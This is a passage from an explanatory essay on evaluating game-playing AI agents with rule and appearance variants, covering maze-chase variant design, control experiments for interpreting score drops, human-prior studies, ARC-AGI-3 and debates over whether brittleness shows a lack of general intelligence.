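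In their published example, a mouse collects cheese while avoiding a cat. The cat originally stays on one platform, but in the variant it can chase the mouse anywhere and sees only what is in its line of sight. The researchers expect the variant to require more planning and more reasoning about what the cat can see. Because the variant changes both how the cat moves and what it knows, a low score would not show which change caused the difficulty. A better first step would be to change the two separately.

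### A ladder of variants for a maze chase

Suppose the base game is a maze with 60 open squares and several loops. On each turn the player moves one square or waits. The player must collect five coins and then leave by a green exit in the top right corner. A red guard takes the shortest route towards the player but rests every third turn. The player loses if the guard catches them or they have not left after 200 turns. Nothing is random, so the designer can replay any game exactly. Li and colleagues made their games deterministic for the same reason.

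A game this small has few enough situations for a program to search them all for the shortest win. The situation depends on the player's square, the guard's square, which coins remain and where the guard is in its three-turn cycle, so there are at most 60 × 60 × 32 × 3 = 345,600 situations.

Each variant below changes one thing in the base game. The variants range from ones where the old solution still works to one where it is pointless.

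| Variant | Change | What it can reveal | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blue guard | The guard is blue | Whether the agent recognises the guard only by its colour | Replay a winning game and confirm that the same moves still win |
| 2. Still guard | The guard never moves | Whether the agent depends on the guard's usual movements | Treat the guard's square as a wall and confirm that the player can reach every coin and the exit |
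| 3. Moved exit | The exit is in the bottom right corner | Whether the agent heads for the exit or for the old corner | Search for a win and confirm that the new exit is not on the way to the old one |
| 4. Slow pickup | The player must wait a turn on a coin to collect it | Whether the agent can find a new rule when a habit fails | Search for a win and confirm that the old winning moves fail |
| 5. Survival | The player wins by avoiding the guard for 200 turns | Whether the agent can use its skills for a new goal | Search for a safe sequence of moves that returns to an earlier situation, since the player can then repeat it |

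The second variant should be at least as easy for people as the base game, so a sharp fall in an agent's score would suggest that it relied on a shortcut. The designer should try the guard on several squares, because the results for Freeway depended on where the cars stopped. The third variant works like the moved coin in CoinRun. The old corner should remain open floor, and the designer should record where the agent goes as well as whether it wins.

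A zero-shot test would be unfair on the last two variants. With slow pickup, an agent can learn the rule only by walking over a coin and seeing that the coin is still there, so it needs several attempts. In the survival game, a language model needs to read the new goal, and an RL agent needs to train with the new reward.

The search program is given all the rules, so it can confirm that a solution exists but not that a player could discover it. For slow pickup, the designer should also watch people play without being told the rule. If few work it out, the game may need a clearer sign, such as a coin that flashes when the player steps on it.

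One maze might happen to be unusually easy or hard for a particular agent, so the designer could generate 50 mazes and use the same ones in the base game and all five variants. Otherwise, the variants would differ in layout as well as in the intended change. For the same reason, if a maze fails a check, the designer would drop it from all six games.

The five changes can be combined in 32 ways, including the base game, but many are not worth testing. For example, moving the exit makes no difference in the survival game. Pairing the moved exit with slow pickup is more useful. An agent that has adapted to each change separately should need little further practice if it can combine what it learned, whereas one that has memorised two complete routes will have to learn a third.

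## What a score on a variant does and does not show

Suppose an RL agent, A, has trained for 10 million steps on the maze chase and then plays the slow-pickup variant, where the player must wait a turn on a coin to collect it. Each of the five coins is worth 10 points, and leaving by the exit with all of them is worth another 50, so a perfect score is 100. Over 50 mazes, A averages 90 on the base game and 20 on the variant.

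At least five things could cause such a drop, so the drop alone does not show that A is brittle. The table pairs each possible cause with a control that would help to rule it out, and gives an invented result.

| Possible cause of the drop | Control | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| The variant is harder | Train another agent on the variant for 10 million steps | It scores 85 |
| A source of reward has gone | Have a program play both versions at random | 10 on the base game, 4 on the variant |
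| A relied on a shortcut | Have people play both versions without telling them the new rule | 75 on the base game, 25 on their first play of the variant |
| A cannot perceive what changed | Start A beside a coin in the base game and see whether it steps onto it | It does so in 48 of 50 mazes |
| A had no chance to learn the rule | Let A practise the variant for a million steps | It then scores 80 |

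### How each control changes the conclusion

The agent trained on the variant reached 85, so extra difficulty probably explains only about five of the 70 points that A lost.

Random play scored six points less, because a player that reaches a coin by chance now usually leaves it behind. After we subtract the random scores, A's lead still falls from 80 points to 16, so the loss of lucky points doesn't explain much either. However, random scores may not reveal the loss of rewards that take skill to reach. In Kangaroo, for example, they didn't show that removing the monkeys took away the agents' main source of points. A better check is a record of where A earned its points, which shows that they came from the coins and the exit. Both are worth as much as before.

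So far, it seems likely that agent A used a shortcut, perhaps memorising routes through the mazes without learning that it needs the coins. This is less certain because people also did badly on their first play. If they had scored 70, A's 20 would have pointed to a problem with A.

Recordings of A's play further weaken the shortcut explanation. An agent repeating a route would walk over each coin and continue to the exit, but A keeps turning back to the coin it failed to collect until the guard catches it. Together with the perception check, this suggests that A can detect the coin and is pursuing it but hasn't learned how to pick it up.

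Researchers can check how much perception affects a language model's score by changing how they present the game. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses a harness with perception, memory and reasoning modules that can be switched on and off separately. Battleday and colleagues rewrote ARC-AGI-3 games as text for a similar reason, but could not copy the logic exactly because some puzzles are inherently spatial. Epoch AI prefers text-based games so that weak vision is not the main cause of a low score. It chose Earthborne Rangers, a card game obscure enough that models are unlikely to know it well.

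After a million steps of practice, A scored 80. A probably could not have known the rule at first and learned it through practice, so its first score of 20 is weak evidence of brittleness. A language model can lack the chance to learn a rule, even over many turns, if its harness discards its reasoning, as happened to GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

### Two comparisons for a recovery

Something other than learning, such as easier mazes in the second test, could explain A's rise from 20 to 80. A frozen copy of A, which plays the same mazes but cannot learn, controls for this. If the frozen copy scores 24 in the second test, learning accounts for 56 points of the rise and easier mazes for the other 4. A frozen copy is even more important in Monopoly, where a rule change can also weaken the opponents.

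The other comparison is with a fresh learner, a new agent of the same kind that starts its training on the variant. If the fresh learner scores 35 after a million steps, A's earlier training has given it a lead of 45 points. If the fresh learner also reaches 80, the earlier training has given A no advantage. If it reaches 88, what A learned earlier has probably held it back.

An agent that beats its frozen copy but not the fresh learner has adapted but gained nothing from knowing the base game. The result also depends on when the agents are compared. The fresh learner scores 85 after 10 million steps on the variant, so a test at that point might show no benefit from A's earlier training even though A learned the rule much faster. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting how many steps each agent needs to reach a particular score.

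### When a good score means little

A second agent, B, scores 88 on slow pickup without any practice. The change may not have affected B, for example if B already tended to pause on coins. To check, researchers can replay B's winning moves from the base game on the variant. If they still win, B did not have to adjust.

Suppose the old moves fail in every maze, so B must have done something different. Its designers then explain that they trained it on a public set of variants, including one very like slow pickup, where the player had to wait to pick up a key.

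The researchers test the agents on a rule that is new to B, under which a coin counts only the second time the player steps on it. B waits on every coin and scores 15. The original A, before any practice on variants, scores 70. It doesn't understand the rule any better than B does, but its habit of turning back to a missed coin happens to suit this rule.

### What people bring to a game

Human scores are a useful control, but people bring years of experience with objects and other games to a new game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this experience helps by making it harder to use. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then made versions that looked or handled differently but had the same structure, reward and shortest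 route.

A different group of 120 people played each version. The researchers told them to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but did not explain the goal.

| Change to the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Climbing a ladder takes an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders become plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
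| Textures like those of platforms and ladders fill the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures fill the empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects become plain blocks among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues are missing | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. The blocks still stood out as places to investigate, and players took much longer once decoys hid them.

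So many people gave up on the hardest version that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. If the average time of 20 minutes excludes people who quit, it probably understates the difficulty.

The altered versions might also have been harder because they looked more cluttered. To check, Dubey and colleagues trained an RL agent on a smaller game with similar changes. Three of the four changes made no significant difference. The agent took nearly twice as long with the fourth, in which platforms and ladders no longer looked alike, and the researchers attribute this to the design of its neural network. Clutter therefore probably wasn't the main reason people slowed down. The control is imperfect because the agent played a simpler game and the results come from only five successful runs per version.

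The choice of variant can therefore determine whether people or agents look more flexible. In the small game, new textures raised people's average time from about one minute to two, while the RL agent needed about four million actions with either set of textures. Judged only by the change in performance, the agent was more robust, but it needed over 600 times as many actions as people did with the new textures.

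Experience can also mislead people. In another of the games, a robot and a princess stood in a space with hidden rewards. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the human players did.

ARC Prize tries to limit the human head start by building its games from basic ideas it expects everyone to have, such as what an object is. It set its human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. On average, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than this baseline when run at maximum reasoning with the provider adapter.

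Human testers cost far less per game than Astra. Astra's run on the semi-private games cost $17,332. That set has 55 games, according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, so the run cost about $315 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### From one suite to other changes

Suppose a suite contains only slow pickup and the second-visit rule. Without practice, A scores 20 on slow pickup and 70 on the second-visit rule, averaging 45, while B scores 88 and 15, averaging 51.5. The designer then adds a rule under which a coin counts on the third visit, and A scores 60 and B scores 10. A's average is now 50 and B's is about 38, although neither agent has changed.

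Neither average measures how well the agents would cope with rule changes in general. The designer chose these three rules rather than drawing them at random from all possible rules, and there is no agreed list to draw from. Testing on 1,000 mazes instead of 50 would make each score more precise, but it would not show how the agents perform under rules outside the suite.

One partial solution is to draw games from a known population. Ying and colleagues based AI GameStore on popular commercial games, so its scores relate to games that many people play. But language models selected and simplified the games, so the sample is not random.

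A suite also becomes less informative as designers and models become familiar with it. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports results on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games separately from those on 20 unpublished ones, because models may have encountered the public games. The unpublished games' author graded their difficulty before seeing any results, so agents' failures could not affect the grades. Even the unpublished games use ideas already familiar to models, such as finding a path or matching objects.

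ARC Prize keeps some of its games more secret than others. AI companies test their models on the semi-private games through an online interface, which carries a small risk of leaks. The foundation runs competition entries on its own servers, so the private games never leave those servers.

Keeping the games secret does not entirely solve the problem, because designers who submit many entries can keep the changes that raise their score without ever seeing a game. *Continual-ARC* (2026) counters this by rounding its scores, limiting the number of runs and allowing for the set of games to be replaced. It acknowledges that only using new rules for every run would remove the problem.

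People could hardly write rules that fast, so a model would probably have to write them. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the rules in Continual-ARC and also tested whether they were solvable. It solved 98.5% of them, and no person has tried them. Scores that high cannot show whether a model finds its own rules easier than rules written by others.

### Does brittleness show a lack of general intelligence?

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, has long seen games as a route to general intelligence. In *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016), he argued that a program able to play almost any video game, and to create a wide variety of them, would be intelligent "by any reasonable standard". In a 2026 paper, summarised by the university's engineering school in *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, he and his colleagues argued that AI was still far from this.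 They pointed out that a program can be superhuman at one game and then play very badly when the game's rules or appearance change slightly.

If intelligence means adapting to new tasks, then skill that depends on one exact version of a game is poor evidence of it. This is a strong argument against programs like the PPO agents that stopped winning at Boxing when their boxer turned red, or the agents trained on CoinRun that ran past a coin that had moved. Programs that plan ahead are more flexible, but they need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games cannot provide. Togelius and colleagues add that language models playing well-known games often rely on software built for that particular game.

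However, brittleness alone cannot show a lack of general intelligence, because people would fail the same test. Players in Dubey and colleagues' study took about 11 times as long when the researchers disguised the game without changing how it worked. But those who persisted learned the disguised game in minutes, whereas the RL agent needed millions of actions to learn a simpler one.

The better argument is therefore about how fast programs learn. Togelius and colleagues propose testing whether a program can win the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without earlier training on them, in about as much playing time as a person needs. *Language and Thought* (2025) sets a similar standard, treating human-level speed at learning almost any game as a good sign of general reasoning.

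Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* compares 37 hours of play for an RL agent with under 10 hours for a typical person. The 37-hour figure comes from an estimate of four million actions, which matches Dubey and colleagues' small game. People finished that game in about a minute, so the comparison greatly understates the gap in speed.

The argument about language models has held up less well. Togelius and colleagues wrote that a model facing an unfamiliar game meets "almost certain failure". Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, with both the standard harness and the provider adapter, contradict this. Neither harness contains instructions for particular games.

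Models may also depend less on software that people build for them. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how Astra won NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt. Kenny had spent months trying to design a harness for the game, but Astra wrote the winning one itself. Because NetHack is well known and its source code was available, the win is better evidence that Astra can carry out a long plan than that it can learn unfamiliar rules.

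None of these results meets the test that Togelius and colleagues propose. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has reached it. ARC-AGI-3's games are small, have fixed goals and involve no chance, whereas many commercial games last tens of hours and require quick reactions. AI GameStore's simplified copies of popular games are closer to the proposed test, but the models that did badly on them are all older than Astra.

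### Do rule changes have to come without warning?

In *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) argue that games can become relevant to AGI research again only if agents have to adapt to sudden rule changes with no warning, no earlier data and no model of the new game.

Knightian uncertainty, a term from economics, means that nobody has a basis for calculating the odds. A backgammon player doesn't know the next roll but knows how likely each number is, whereas a chess player whose rook suddenly starts moving like a bishop had no way to estimate the chance of that. Samothrakis and colleagues describe games of Knightian uncertainty, in which the transitions, rewards, actions and observations can all change abruptly at any point.

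The best case for Samothrakis and colleagues' view is that designers can prepare an agent for any change they expect. If they know the rook's move may change, they can train the agent on thousands of versions of chess until it treats a new move as an ordinary random event. Samothrakis and colleagues also criticise contests such as GVGAI for usually giving agents a model of each game.

This is a good reason to hide a change from an agent's designers, but not a reason to hide it from the agent. If researchers wrote a rule on the morning of the test and gave it to the agent in plain English, the designers would have no time to prepare. Scientific American describes a "Gardner test" of this kind, in which testers surprise an AI with the rules of a game and expect it to follow them without human help.

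A test that states the altered rules measures whether an agent can understand and apply them. This ability is useful because people often announce rule changes, such as new laws or house rules in Monopoly. If a change is unannounced, the agent must also notice it and work out the new rule. When an agent fails this kind of test, researchers need a second test with the rule stated to find out whether it couldn't discover the rule or couldn't apply it.

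Samothrakis and colleagues' own proposal doesn't fully meet their standard either. An agent trained on chess would move on to variants such as Chess960, which randomises the pieces' starting positions, and then to different games such as poker and backgammon. It would get five to ten demonstration games for each new setting, so it would have data about the game before playing, and designers who had read the proposal would know what to expect. This would be a useful test of learning from a few examples, but it wouldn't test how an agent reacts when a rule changes mid-game.

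The player also needs some way to discover a sudden rule change. If the rook's move changes and the player loses before anyone moves a rook, the result does not measure the player's ability to adapt. Samothrakis and colleagues accept that an agent may need hints that connect the new situation to what it already knows. In chess, seeing an opponent's rook move diagonally could be such a hint, and researchers could count how many times after that the agent still tries to move its own rook in a straight line.
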